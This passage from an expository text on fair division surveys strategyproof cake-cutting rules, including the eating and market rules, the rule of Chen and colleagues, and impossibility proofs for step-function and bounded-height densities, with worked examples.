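3. Agent 2 now puts a small fraction δ of her value on $A_2$ and the rest on $A_1$. She gets $A_2$, which nobody else wants. If δ is less than the fraction of the cake's value that the rule guarantees, she must get part of $A_1$ too.

If agent 2 values *R* uniformly, as in step 2, they can therefore get more of it by reporting the density from step 3. Bei and colleagues use two agents and take the whole cake as *R*. They need to handle only exact envy-freeness, so agent 2's density on $A_2$ can be half that on $A_1$ instead of close to zero.

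Unlike in the main impossibility theorem, the two-agent argument here can be extended by adding agents who value only other parts of the cake. A non-wasteful rule cannot give them the cake that agents 1 and 2 dispute, so the conflict between those two remains however many agents are added.

The table compares the results. All of them concern strategyproof, deterministic rules for step functions.

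| Result | Efficiency condition | Fairness excluded | Agents in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schummer, applied to cake | Pareto optimality | α-proportionality for every α > 0 | Two, both hungry |
| Aziz and Ye | Non-wastefulness | Robust proportionality | Two |
| Bei and colleagues | Non-wastefulness | Envy-freeness | Two |
| Menon and Larson | Non-wastefulness | α-proportionality for every α > 0 | Any *n* ≥ 2 |
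| Bu and colleagues | Non-wastefulness | α-proportionality for every α > 0, even for monotone densities with one breakpoint | Two |

Menon and Larson's densities may need many breakpoints, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ can consist of many intervals. Bu and colleagues keep only the last interval of the first division, so their densities need just one breakpoint.

Menon and Larson also allow small gains from lying. They show that no non-wasteful, proportional rule can keep every possible gain below 1/(3*n*) of the cake's value, which is a sixth for two agents. They found no rule that comes close to this bound.

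### Fair and efficient rules that reward lying

Fairness and efficiency are easy to combine if strategyproofness is not required. Aziz and Ye's two rules for dividing the intervals between pooled breakpoints do so in different ways, and both run in polynomial time.

#### The eating rule

In the Controlled Cake Eating Algorithm, all agents eat at the same speed. Each starts with the interval where her density is highest and moves on to her next favourite when that interval is gone. She never eats cake she does not want, and the process ends when all wanted cake is gone. Aziz and Ye took the idea from Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin's probabilistic serial rule, which they used to assign houses. Under that rule, people "eat" the probability of getting each house.

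An agent who likes several intervals equally can eat from any of them, and the algorithm solves a series of network-flow problems to decide how much she eats from each. For example, agent 1 is the agent with densities 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 has a flat density. Agent 1 starts on the first quarter. Agent 2 has no favourite, so he can eat the last quarter, which agent 1 doesn't want. They then share the middle half. Each gets a total length of 1/2, worth 3/4 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2.

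The resulting allocation is always robustly envy-free. For any height *c*, an agent eats at full speed, and only from the part of the cake where her density is at least *c*, until that part is gone, so nobody can get more of it than she does. The rule is also non-wasteful, but not always Pareto optimal.

#### The market rule

The Market Equilibrium Algorithm chooses the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values. If $x_{ij}$ is the length agent *i* gets from interval *j*, $c_{ij}$ is her density there and $\ell_j$ is the interval's length, it solves

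$$\max\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}V_i\quad\text{where}\quad V_i=\sum_j c_{ij}x_{ij},\qquad \sum_i x_{ij}\le \ell_j,\qquad x_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Maximising the product of the agents' utilities is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, which is a convex programme that a computer can solve efficiently. The resulting allocation is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would raise the product.

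It is also envy-free, which is easiest to see by treating the cake as a market. Every agent gets one unit of money that she can spend only on cake. At the right prices, each agent spends all her money on the cake that gives her the most value per unit of money, and all the cake is sold. The resulting allocations are exactly those that maximise the product. No agent envies another, because all have the same budget and each could have bought any other agent's piece.

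With the same two agents as before, agent 1 gets the first quarter and a length of 1/8 from the middle half, while agent 2 gets everything else. Each agent values their own piece at 0.625. The first quarter costs twice as much per unit of length as the rest of the cake because agent 1 values it twice as highly. Under the eating rule, agent 1 paid nothing extra for the first quarter and got a piece she values at 0.75.

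#### Why robust fairness excludes Pareto optimality

Aziz and Ye prove that no rule, strategyproof or not, can be both robustly proportional and Pareto optimal. Suppose each agent's density is constant on each half of the cake. Agent 1 values the left half at 0.9 and the right at 0.1, while agent 2 values them at 0.6 and 0.4.

Both agents prefer the left half, so robust proportionality entitles each to at least half of it, and each gets exactly half. Each is also entitled to half of the total length, so they must split the right half equally too. Each agent's value is then 0.5, the same as under the eating rule.

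The market rule gives agent 1 five sixths of the left half, and agent 2 the remaining sixth and all of the right half. Agent 1's value rises to 0.75 and agent 2's stays at 0.5, so the equal split was not Pareto optimal. But the market allocation depends on agent 2's exact heights. If she really valued the halves at 0.9 and 0.1, which ranks them in the same order, her piece would be worth only 0.25 to her.

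In general, when agent 1 has the stronger relative preference for the left half, a Pareto optimal rule cannot both give agent 1 some of the right half and give agent 2 some of the left half, because the two could trade these parts and both gain. But robust proportionality requires such a split whenever both agents prefer the left half.

#### A lie under the eating rule

Aziz and Ye show that agents can manipulate the eating rule by pointing out that it coincides with the probabilistic serial rule in simple cases. Researchers already knew that people could gain by lying under that rule if there were more objects than people. Two agents and three intervals of equal length are enough for an example:

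| | Left third | Middle third | Right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's values | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If both agents are honest, agent 1 eats the left third while agent 2 eats the middle third, and then they share the right third. Agent 1 gets a value of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and agent 2 gets 0.7.

Suppose agent 1 claims to prefer the middle third to the left third. Both agents now start in the middle and eat half of it each. Agent 1 then eats the left third, which is still untouched because agent 2 likes it least, while agent 2 eats the right third. Agent 1 gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and agent 2's value falls to 0.65.

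The lie works because agent 1 can safely leave her favourite part for later and compete first for the part that agent 2 would otherwise take. The lie changes only the heights and keeps the breakpoints the same. Under this rule, an agent who exaggerates heights without changing the order of her preferences gets the same piece, so she can gain from a lie about heights only if it changes that order.

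#### A lie under the market rule

Under the market rule, an agent can gain by exaggeration alone. Suppose agent 1 values the left half at 0.75 and the right half at 0.25, and agent 2 values each half at 0.5. If both report honestly, agent 1 gets the left half and agent 2 gets the right half. Now suppose agent 2 pretends to prefer the left half.

| Values agent 2 reports (left, right) | Agent 2 gets | True value to agent 2 | Value to agent 1 |
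|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (honest) | The right half | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | The right half and 1/6 of the left half | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | The right half and 2/7 of the left half | 0.643 | 0.536 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2/3 of the left half | 0.333 | 0.5 |

To check the third row, let *x* be the fraction of the left half that agent 1 gets. At the optimum she gets nothing from the right half, so the rule maximises

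$$0.75x\,\bigl(0.7(1-x)+0.3\bigr)=0.75x\,(1-0.7x),$$

which gives *x* = 1/1.4 = 5/7. Agent 2 gets the other two sevenths, worth 1/7 to her, and the right half, worth 1/2.

Agent 2 gains by changing the market prices. With honest reports, each half costs one agent's full budget. When agent 2 falsely reports interest in the left half, its price rises to 1.4 and the price of the right half falls to 0.6. Agent 1 can no longer afford the whole left half. Agent 2 buys the right half, which she would have received anyway, and has 0.4 left to spend on the left half.

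As agent 2's reported value for the left half approaches 0.75 from below, the true value of her share approaches 2/3. If she reports more than 0.75, she counts in the market as the agent with the stronger preference for the left half and buys nothing on the right, so the true value of her share drops to 1/3. She therefore needs to know agent 1's valuation quite well to use this lie safely.

Lies don't hurt honest agents under the equal-split rule, but they do here. Agent 1 loses 0.214 when agent 2 reports 0.7 and 0.3. An honest agent still gets her fair share, but a liar can take much of what she would have had beyond it. When densities are piecewise uniform, the two rules give the same allocation and are strategyproof.

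### When two agents can have all three properties

All three properties can hold together if agents have few enough possible preferences. For two agents who each receive a single interval, Bhattacharya and Khare determine exactly when this happens. Each agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of closed intervals, which need not come from a density. A ranking is *monotonic* if all intervals of length zero are equally good and every interval is strictly better than any smaller interval inside it.

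A ranking that comes from a density is monotonic when the agent is hungry, but some monotonic rankings do not come from any density. For example, an agent may value an interval at its length times the distance from its left end to the right end of the cake. She then values two adjacent intervals together at more than the sum of their separate values.

Every monotonic ranking has a single balanced cut. As mentioned earlier, a rule with all three properties exists for a class of monotonic rankings if and only if the class has at most two distinct balanced cuts. Such a class can still contain infinitely many rankings, since many rankings can share a balanced cut. For example, if agents care only about length, all balanced cuts are at 1/2, and cutting there satisfies all three properties.

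"Pareto optimal" here means that no other division into single intervals is better for someone and worse for nobody. With this restriction, Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Bhattacharya and Khare show that an envy-free allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when it uses the whole cake, so their theorem still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that no cake be left over. This equivalence fails if agents may get several intervals. For example, the equal-split rule is envy-free and allocates the whole cake, but there is often another allocation that both agents prefer.

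#### Cut-and-choose with only two possible cuts

When the balanced cuts can take exactly two values, only two rules have all three properties. Both are versions of cut-and-choose, one with agent 1 as the cutter and the other with agent 2. Suppose the possible values are 1/4 and 3/4, and agent 1 cuts. She gets [0, 1/4] if she reports 1/4 and [3/4, 1] if she reports 3/4. Agent 2 gets the rest in both cases.

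Agent 2's report has no effect, and she never envies agent 1. Agent 1 has no reason to lie either. If her balanced cut is at 1/4, she likes [0, 1/4] as much as [1/4, 1], so she prefers it to [3/4, 1], which is all she could get by lying. The case of 3/4 is symmetric.

The rule works because agent 1 always gets the outer piece, even when agent 2 is indifferent between the two pieces. Suppose the balanced cuts are at 1/4 for agent 1 and 3/4 for agent 2, and agent 1 falsely reports 3/4. If agent 2 then took the right-hand piece, agent 1 would get [0, 3/4] instead of [0, 1/4]. If a third balanced cut were possible, for example at 1/2, agent 2 would sometimes strictly prefer the outer piece, and the rule could no longer always give it to agent 1.

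If all balanced cuts are at the same point, every rule that cuts there has all three properties. Both agents are indifferent between the pieces, so the rule can change who gets which piece from one profile to another.

#### Agents who can have too much

Bhattacharya and Khare also study agents who do not always want more. A ranking is *single-peaked in quantity* if it satisfies the following conditions:

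- It is complete, transitive and continuous, and all intervals of length zero are equally good.
- Any interval of positive length that starts at the left end of the cake is better than no cake.
- Some interval starting at the left end and some interval finishing at the right end are both among the agent's favourites of all intervals. At each end, an interval becomes worse as its length moves away from that of the favourite.

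The ideal lengths at the two ends may differ. Every monotonic ranking meets these conditions, with the whole cake as the favourite at both ends, so the impossibility still holds if the class contains three monotonic rankings with different balanced cuts. No density, even one that is negative in places, can produce a single-peaked ranking that is not monotonic, so these results also cover preferences outside the usual model of cake-cutting.

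A positive result is possible when there is a point *c* such that every agent's favourite interval at the left end finishes at or before *c*, and her favourite at the right end starts at or after *c*. The rule can then give agent 1 her favourite interval at the left end and agent 2 hers at the right end. For example, if agent 1 wants exactly 0.3 of the cake and agent 2 wants exactly 0.4, and neither cares where her piece lies, they get [0, 0.3] and [0.6, 1]. Each gets one of her favourites among all intervals, so she has no reason to lie or to envy the other, and no other allocation is better for anyone. Leaving the middle of the cake unallocated is therefore efficient in this case.

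## Piecewise-uniform valuations, where fair strategyproof rules exist

If every density is piecewise-uniform, there is a deterministic rule that is strategyproof, envy-free and Pareto optimal for any number of agents. Each agent *i* reports only the part of the cake she wants, $W_i$, and values a piece in proportion to the length of $W_i$ it contains.

This makes efficiency easier to achieve than with general step functions. If every wanted part goes to an agent who wants it, the agents' total useful length is as large as possible, so one agent can gain only if another loses. Every non-wasteful allocation is therefore Pareto optimal.

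### The rule of Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia

Chen and colleagues serve the agents in rounds, starting with those who compete for the least cake:

1. For every group of remaining agents, measure the remaining cake that at least one member wants, and divide this length by the number of members.
2. Choose the group with the smallest average.
3. Give each member exactly that length, taken only from cake she wants. This uses up all the remaining cake that the group wants.
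4. Remove the group and its cake, and repeat with the other agents.

The rule discards whatever nobody wants. In symbols, if *X* is the remaining cake and |·| denotes length, the average for a group *S* is

$$\operatorname{avg}(S,X)=\frac{\left|\,X\cap\bigcup_{i\in S}W_i\right|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose A wants only [0, 0.2], while B and C want the whole cake.

| Group | Length its members want | Average |
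|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B alone, or C alone | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.333 |

A has the smallest average and gets [0, 0.2]. In the next round, [0.2, 1] remains. B and C each have an average of 0.8 alone but 0.4 as a pair, so each gets a length of 0.4.

The rule makes the lengths of the agents' pieces as equal as their wants allow. It does not equalise values, since A gets everything she wants and B and C get 40% of what they want. Chen and colleagues prove that, among allocations that give agents only cake they want, no other has a longer shortest piece, a greater total length for its two shortest pieces, and so on for the three shortest and beyond.

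#### Why the division is feasible

Some groups of agents cannot divide all the cake they want equally. If one agent wants [0, 0.2] and another wants [0.3, 0.7], their average is 0.3, but the first agent wants only 0.2. Chen and colleagues use a flow network to show that the group with the smallest average can always divide its cake equally.

The rule cuts the remaining cake at every endpoint the agents report and builds a flow network from the resulting intervals. Links run from a source to each interval, from each interval to the group members who want it, and from each member to a sink. The capacity is the interval's length on each link from the source, the average *a* on each link to the sink, and unlimited on the links in between. If a flow fills every link to the sink, the flow from an interval to a member is the amount of that interval the member receives.

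By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. Suppose the group has *s* members and we cut the links from *t* of them to the sink, which removes a capacity of *ta*. We must then cut the links into every interval that any of the other *s* − *t* members wants. Their total length is at least (*s* − *t*)*a*, because no group has an average below *a*. Every separation therefore removes at least *sa*, so the network can carry enough flow to give each member *a*.

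The network also lets the rule run in polynomial time. Thirty agents form more than a billion groups, but a computer does not have to check them all. It can give every agent's link to the sink the same capacity and search for the largest capacity at which the flow still fills all of these links. Just above that capacity, the minimum cut identifies a group with the smallest average.

### Why the rule is fair and strategyproof

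The averages never fall from one round to the next. If a group had a smaller average than the group chosen just before it, the two groups combined would also have had a smaller average than the earlier group, and the rule would have chosen the combined group in the earlier round.

The rule is therefore envy-free. An agent does not envy members of her own group, who get the same length as she does, or members of earlier groups, who get no more. Members of later groups get none of the cake she wants, because her group has used it all up. Since the rule is also non-wasteful, it is proportional.

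#### Claiming too much or too little

In the example, A already gets everything she wants, so lying cannot help her. If she claims [0, 0.5], the smallest average becomes 1/3, for all three agents together. She then gets a length of 1/3 from [0, 0.5], but as little as 0.033 of that length may lie in [0, 0.2]. If B claims only [0, 0.5], A still goes first, and B then has an average of 0.3 alone, so he gets 0.3 instead of 0.4.

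Exaggerating can hurt even an agent who doesn't get everything she wants, though she is more tempted to try it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both want [0, 0.6], so each gets a length of 0.3 if both are honest. If agent 1 claims the whole cake, the average for the pair rises to 0.5 and each gets that length. But agent 2's share comes entirely from [0, 0.6], which leaves agent 1 with a length of 0.1 that she wants and 0.4 that is worthless to her.

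An agent does not gain by hiding her interest in cake that only she wants. Suppose agent 1 wants [0, 0.6] and agent 2 wants [0.4, 1]. If both report honestly, each gets 0.5. If agent 1 hides her interest in [0, 0.2], the average falls to 0.4 and she gets [0.2, 0.6]. She gains 0.1 of the cake that both want but loses 0.2 that only she wants. With two agents, hiding a length *k* of such cake wins at most *k*/2 of the shared part.

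#### The general argument

Suppose agent *i* would receive length *a* in round *k* if she reported honestly. Her report affects only the averages of groups that include her. To be served in an earlier round, she must lower the average of such a group to the smallest average in that round, and she then receives only that average. It is at most *a*, because averages never fall from one round to the next.

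If she is not served earlier, the rounds before *k* are unchanged. Let *S* be the group, of size *s*, that she would have belonged to in round *k*. The remaining cake that the members of *S* truly want has length *sa*, and it includes all the remaining cake that *i* truly wants.

Now suppose her lie gets her a length above *a*. The group that the rule chooses in round *k* then has an average of at least *a*. If it includes her, its average is the length she gets. If it doesn't, her lie has not changed its average, which was already at least *a*. Every other member of *S* therefore gets at least *a*, in this round or later. They report honestly, so all of this comes from the cake that *S* wants, which leaves at most

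$$sa-(s-1)a=a$$

of useful cake for agent *i*. The extra length she gets is worthless to her.

### What a third height would change

The last step of this argument measures everything in length. That is enough when an agent's value density is always either zero or one positive constant, because every unit of cake she wants is then worth the same to her.

Suppose instead that agent 1's density is nine times as high on the left half of the cake as on the right, and agent 2's is flat. If the rule depends only on which parts of the cake each agent wants, both claim everything and each gets a length of 0.5. Suppose each gets half of the left side and half of the right, which agent 1 values at 50% of the cake. If she claims to want only the left side, she gets all of it, which she values at 90%. She gains because she exchanges cake from the right for cake she values nine times as much. With a piecewise-uniform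 valuation, all the cake she wants has the same value per unit of length, so exchanging one wanted piece for another of equal length wouldn't help her.

An agent with a piecewise-uniform density equally values all the cake she wants, so she can lie only about where it begins and ends. If she also had to report the density's heights, she could lie about those, as agents can under the eating and market rules.

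Even with piecewise-uniform valuations, some fair rules are not strategyproof. As shown earlier, agents can manipulate the equal-split rule by overstating what they want. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, if one agent wants half the cake and the other wants all of it, the first gets the entire half she wants, wherever it lies.

### Markets, eating and groups of liars

Aziz and Ye designed their market and eating rules for piecewise-constant densities, but proved that both coincide with the rule of Chen and colleagues when densities are piecewise-uniform.

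The connection with eating is that the group with the least wanted cake per head runs out first, after each member has eaten the group's average. In the market, each agent has one unit of money, and the price per unit of length of the cake a group buys is 1 divided by the group's average. A pays 5 per unit for [0, 0.2], while B and C pay 2.5 per unit for the rest and can each afford 0.4. The rule of Chen and colleagues therefore also maximises the product of the agents' values, and *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes it this way.

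Aziz and Ye also prove that the rule is *group-strategyproof*, meaning that no group of agents can lie together so that one member gains and no member loses. In the example, B and C could reduce A's share by both claiming only [0, 0.3]. The average for all three would then be 0.1, so A would lose 0.1, but B and C would each lose 0.3.

### All the rules for two agents at opposite ends

Other strategyproof rules exist for piecewise-uniform densities. Maya and Nisan (2012), in *Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting*, find all the non-wasteful ones for a simple case. Agent 1 wants an interval [0, *a*] at the left end, agent 2 wants [1 − *b*, 1] at the right end, and the rule must give each an interval at her own end. These rules differ only in how they divide the overlap.

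They prove that a deterministic, non-wasteful rule of this kind is strategyproof if and only if there is a fixed number θ between 0 and 1 such that the agents get pieces of length

$$c=\min\{a,\ \max\{1-b,\ \theta\}\},\qquad d=\min\{b,\ \max\{1-a,\ 1-\theta\}\}.$$

In effect, the rule divides the cake at θ. Each agent is entitled to the cake on her side, and she can get cake on the other side only where the other agent doesn't want it. With θ = 1/2, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, agent 1 gets [0, 0.7] and agent 2 gets [0.7, 1].

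To see why no other rule works, fix agent 2's report *b*. Agent 1's piece cannot shrink as her claim *a* grows, because she could then gain by claiming less. If she gets less than she claims, claiming more cannot enlarge her piece, because she could then gain by exaggerating. She therefore gets everything she claims up to some cap μ(*b*) that depends only on agent 2's report. The same holds for agent 2.

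Let θ be agent 1's share when both want the whole cake, so that agent 2's cap is 1 − θ when agent 1 wants everything. Agent 2 then gets min{*b*, 1 − θ} and agent 1 gets the rest. Since agent 1 wants everything, the rest is also her cap:

$$\mu(b)=1-\min\{b,\,1-\theta\}=\max\{1-b,\,\theta\}.$$

Only θ = 1/2 gives an envy-free rule, because two agents who both want everything must get half each. This rule gives the agents what they would get under the rule of Chen and colleagues. So for agents at opposite ends of the cake, only one rule is fair, strategyproof and non-wasteful.

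The result extends only partly to arbitrary wanted sets. For any strategyproof, non-wasteful rule, Maya and Nisan again let θ be agent 1's share when both agents want everything. They show that, for each pair of wanted lengths, the rule gives the agents the same lengths as the formula above on at least one profile with those wanted lengths. The rule may divide the cake differently on other such profiles, but one matching profile for each pair is enough to carry over limits on a rule's worst-case performance.

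#### How much total value strategyproofness costs

Maya and Nisan use this to bound *welfare*, the sum of the two agents' values when each values the whole cake at 1. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than about 93.3% of the maximum welfare. They also prove the bound directly, with an argument that covers wasteful or randomised rules.

If both agents want everything, one of them, say agent 1, gets an expected length of at most 1/2. Now suppose she wants only [0, 1 − τ] and agent 2 still wants everything. She still gets at most 1/2, since otherwise she would have made this smaller claim in the first case. Welfare is highest if she gets all she wants, which gives a total of 1 + τ. The rule achieves at most

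$$\frac{1/2}{1-\tau}+\frac12 .$$

The ratio of this to 1 + τ is smallest at τ = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268, where it equals $1/(8-4\sqrt3)\approx 0.933$. Agent 1 then wants about 73% of the cake. The best possible welfare is 1.268, but a strategyproof rule gets at most 1.183.

For two agents, the rule of Chen and colleagues achieves this bound. Caragiannis and colleagues had already found that envy-freeness alone causes the same worst-case welfare loss, so requiring strategyproofness as well does not lower the welfare guarantee.

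### When the rule may not discard cake

The rule of Chen and colleagues discards any cake that nobody claims. This does not reduce efficiency if the reports are honest, but it is essential for strategyproofness. When agent 1 hid her interest in [0, 0.2] above, the lie failed because nobody got that piece. If the rule had given her that piece as leftover cake, she would have ended up with all of [0, 0.6].

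Chen and colleagues give an example in which the rule gives the left half of the unclaimed cake to agent 1 and the right half to agent 2. Agent 1 wants [0, 0.6] and agent 2 wants [0, 0.2]. If both are honest, agent 2 gets [0, 0.2] and agent 1 gets [0.2, 0.6], two thirds of what she wants. If agent 1 claims only [0, 0.2], she gets half of that interval plus [0.2, 0.6] from the unclaimed cake, which is five sixths of what she wants.

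A designer cannot always avoid this by leaving cake unallocated. Bei and colleagues point out that hostile neighbours may later dispute a strip of land left between them. When the resource is a set of chores, free disposal would let the rule leave all of them undone.

#### Eating from opposite ends

For two agents with piecewise-uniform densities, Bei and colleagues give a rule that allocates the whole cake and is strategyproof, envy-free and Pareto optimal. It finds the smallest *x* for which the length agent 1 wants in [0, *x*] equals the length agent 2 wants in [*x*, 1]. Agent 1 gets all the cake she wants to the left of *x*, and everything to the right of *x* that agent 2 does not want. Agent 2 gets the rest.

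One can picture the agents eating towards each other from the two ends at equal speed, each skipping what she doesn't want. In the example where the other rule failed, *x* = 0.1, so agent 1 gets [0, 0.1] and [0.2, 1], and agent 2 gets [0.1, 0.2]. If agent 1 claims to want only [0, 0.2], she gets the same piece, because the rule gives her the cake to the right of *x* that agent 2 doesn't want, whether or not she claims it.

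Let *h*(*x*) be the length of cake agent 2 wants to the right of *x*. Whatever agent 1 reports, if the cut is at *x*, she gets a length *h*(*x*) of the cake she claimed to the left of the cut, and everything agent 2 doesn't want to the right of it.

- If a lie moves the cut to the left, she loses any cake between the two cuts that both agents want, and gains nothing in return.
- If a lie moves the cut to the right, *h*(*x*) can only fall, so she gets no more cake from the left. The part to the right of the cut also shrinks.
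- If the cut stays where it is, honesty already gets her all the cake she wants to the left of it.

The argument for agent 2 is symmetric. The rule is envy-free because agent 1 gets length *h*(*x*) of the cake she wants from the left of the cut and loses at most *h*(*x*) on the right, so she keeps at least half of what she wants. The same holds for agent 2.

The rule also works for chores. Bei and colleagues treat each agent's costs as values, apply the rule, and then swap the two pieces. An agent minimizes her cost after the swap by getting the highest-cost piece she can before it, which she already does by reporting truthfully.

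When the agents want intervals at opposite ends of the cake, this rule gives them the same useful lengths as Maya and Nisan's formula with θ = 1/2. But if agent 1 wants everything and agent 2 wants only [0, 0.5], agent 1 gets 0.75 and agent 2 gets 0.25, whereas the rule of Chen and colleagues gives each 0.5. So once two agents can want any part of the cake, more than one rule is fair, strategyproof and non-wasteful.

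### What a rule must give up to allocate everything

The same example shows a drawback of the rule, which is that it is not *anonymous*: an agent's value depends on her number as well as on the reports. The agent who wants everything gets 0.75 as agent 1, but if the two agents swap roles, so that agent 1 wants [0, 0.5] and agent 2 wants everything, each gets 0.5. The rule also depends on the position of the piece an agent wants. If agent 1 wants [0.5, 1] instead of [0, 0.5], her share falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

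Bei and colleagues prove that these defects are unavoidable. Their results on connected pieces and position, mentioned earlier for envy-free rules, also hold under a much weaker fairness condition. The table shows what a strategyproof rule for two agents cannot achieve if it must allocate the whole cake.

| Property excluded | Fairness assumed | Wanted sets used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | None | Intervals [0, $x_i$] |
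| Connected pieces | Each agent gets something she wants | Intervals [0, $x_i$] |
| Values that do not depend on position | Each agent gets something she wants | Any finite union of intervals |

The last two results need some fairness condition, because giving the whole cake to agent 1 is strategyproof, connected and independent of position. For proportional rules, Bei and colleagues extend the last result to any even number of agents.

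The result on anonymity also implies that no extension of Chen and colleagues' rule that hands out the leftover cake can be strategyproof. Nobody claims this cake, so it is worth nothing by the reported densities, and the values agents receive stay anonymous however the rule distributes it.

#### Why connected pieces fail

Bei and colleagues give a short proof for the case where pieces must be connected and the rule must be envy-free. Suppose both agents want [0, *x*]. Then one agent gets [0, *x*/2] and the other, agent 2, gets [*x*/2, 1].

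If agent 2 instead wants a longer interval [0, *y*], she must still get [*x*/2, 1], because she could get that piece by claiming [0, *x*] and agent 1 needs the rest. Now suppose both want [0, *y*]. If agent 1 got the left piece [0, *y*/2], then in the previous case she could have claimed [0, *y*] and gotten more than [0, *x*/2]. So agent 1 must get the right piece.

The agents thus change sides whenever the interval that both want gets longer. With three lengths *x* < *y* < *z*, they would have to change sides between *x* and *y*, between *y* and *z*, and between *x* and *z*, which is impossible.

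Free disposal removes the contradiction. If agent 1 wants the longer interval, [0, $x_1$], the rule can give her [$x_1$/2, $x_1$], give agent 2 [0, $x_1$/2] and discard the rest. If agent 2 wants the longer interval, the agents swap roles. This rule is strategyproof and envy-free when both agents want intervals that start at 0.

#### Why anonymity fails

The proof for anonymity uses the fact that someone must get the cake just beyond what both agents want. The proof is simplest for envy-free rules. Suppose both agents want [0, *x*] and agent 1 gets a short interval just to the right of *x*. If she actually wants [0, *y*], with *y* inside that interval, she must get all of [*x*, *y*] and half of [0, *x*], since she could get this much by claiming [0, *x*]. By anonymity, agent 2 must get the same if the agents swap reports.

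When both want [0, *y*], they must therefore split [*x*, *y*] evenly. If agent 1 got more than half of [*x*, *y*], agent 2 would get more than half of [0, *x*] to make up for it. An agent 2 who wanted only [0, *x*] could then gain by claiming to want [0, *y*], because she gets only half of [0, *x*] if she reports truthfully.

This holds for every *x* and every *y* slightly to its right. By a counting argument, some *y* must work for infinitely many *x*. The division of [0, *y*] would then have to split [*x*, *y*] evenly for infinitely many starting points *x*. But a division into finitely many intervals has only finitely many such starting points, because each interval contains at most one.

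#### The cost in welfare

Allocating the whole cake also lowers the welfare guarantee. Bei and colleagues show that strategyproof, envy-free rules for two agents can then guarantee at most 3/4 of the maximum welfare, compared with 0.933 under free disposal, and that their own rule achieves 3/4.

Suppose both agents want only a tiny interval [0, ε], and agent 1 also gets *B*, at least half of the remaining cake. If she actually wants both [0, ε] and *B*, she must get all of *B* and half of [0, ε], because she could get that by hiding her interest in *B*. Agent 2 gets only half of what he wants, so welfare is about 1.5. Giving him all of [0, ε] would raise welfare to nearly 2 and barely reduce agent 1's value.

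### More agents and fewer cuts

Bei and colleagues do not extend their two-agent rule to three or more agents with arbitrary piecewise-uniform densities, and they say such a rule might not exist. Li and colleagues still cite the result only for two agents.

Bei and colleagues have a rule for any number of agents when each wants a single interval [0, $x_i$]. Agents have such preferences when they share a machine and each has a deadline after which machine time is useless to her. The rule puts the agents in a fixed order and gives them adjacent intervals of equal length, making that length as large as possible without any agent's interval passing her deadline. An agent whose interval ends at her deadline then leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining cake. The last agent gets everything that is left. The rule is strategyproof, envy-free and Pareto optimal.

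With A, B and C from the first example, in that order, the first round gives them [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.6]. A leaves, and B and C get [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, 1]. The totals are again 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

Other rules are designed to use few cuts. *Envy-free Mechanisms with Minimum Number of Cuts* (Alijani, Farhadi and colleagues, 2017) gives a strategyproof and envy-free rule for agents who each want a single interval of the cake. The rule makes at most 2*n* − 2 cuts for *n* agents. If the intervals also satisfy an ordering condition, a simpler version gives every agent a connected piece.

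## Densities with few heights and monotone densities

A fair strategyproof rule exists when every density is piecewise-uniform, but none exists when agents may report any step function. Bu and colleagues looked for the boundary between these cases by limiting either the heights a density can take or its shape.

### Limiting the heights

Suppose each agent rates the parts of the cake on a scale from 0 to *k*, so that every density takes its heights from {0, 1/*k*, 2/*k*, …, 1}. A density may still have any number of breakpoints. Limiting the heights in some such way is realistic, since few people could say whether an hour of server time is worth 0.61 or 0.62 to them.

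With *k* = 1, densities are piecewise-uniform, and the rule of Chen and colleagues is strategyproof and proportional. Bu and colleagues prove that for every *k* ≥ 3, no deterministic rule has both properties, even for two agents and even if the rule may discard cake.

Their proof reuses the six instances from the main theorem but changes the heights to ones that the scale permits. Each small height ε becomes zero, and the other intermediate heights become 1/*k* or (*k* − 1)/*k*. The table again lists heights on $X_{11}$, $X_{12}$, $X_{21}$ and $X_{22}$, where $X_{12}$ is now the part of $X_1$ that agent 1 does not get in instance 3.

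| Instance | Agent 1's heights | Agent 2's heights | What the rule must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Give $X_1$ to agent 1 and $X_2$ to agent 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | The same |
| 3 | 1/*k*, 1/*k*, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Give $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$ to agent 1 and $X_{22}$ to agent 2 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1/*k*, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | The same |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (*k* − 1)/*k*, 0, 1, 1 | Give $X_1$ to agent 1 and $X_2$ to agent 2 |
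| 6 | 1, 0, 1/*k*, 0 | (*k* − 1)/*k*, 0, 1, 1 | No allocation works |

The reasoning for the first five instances is nearly the same as before. Instance 4 is simpler because agent 1 wants only $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$. She could get both by reporting her density from instance 3, so she must also get both when she reports honestly.

In instance 6, agent 1 could report a flat density and get $X_1$, which is worth 1/4 to her. Even all of $X_{21}$ is worth only 1/(4*k*), so she needs a length of at least 1/4 − 1/(4*k*) from $X_{11}$. That leaves agent 2 at most 1/(4*k*) of $X_{11}$. Agent 2 also gets at most 1/4 from $X_2$, since otherwise the agent 2 of instance 4 would gain by lying. Agent 2's value is therefore at most the left side of this inequality, while proportionality requires at least the right side:

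$$\frac14+\frac{k-1}{4k^2}\;<\;\frac14+\frac{k-1}{8k}.$$

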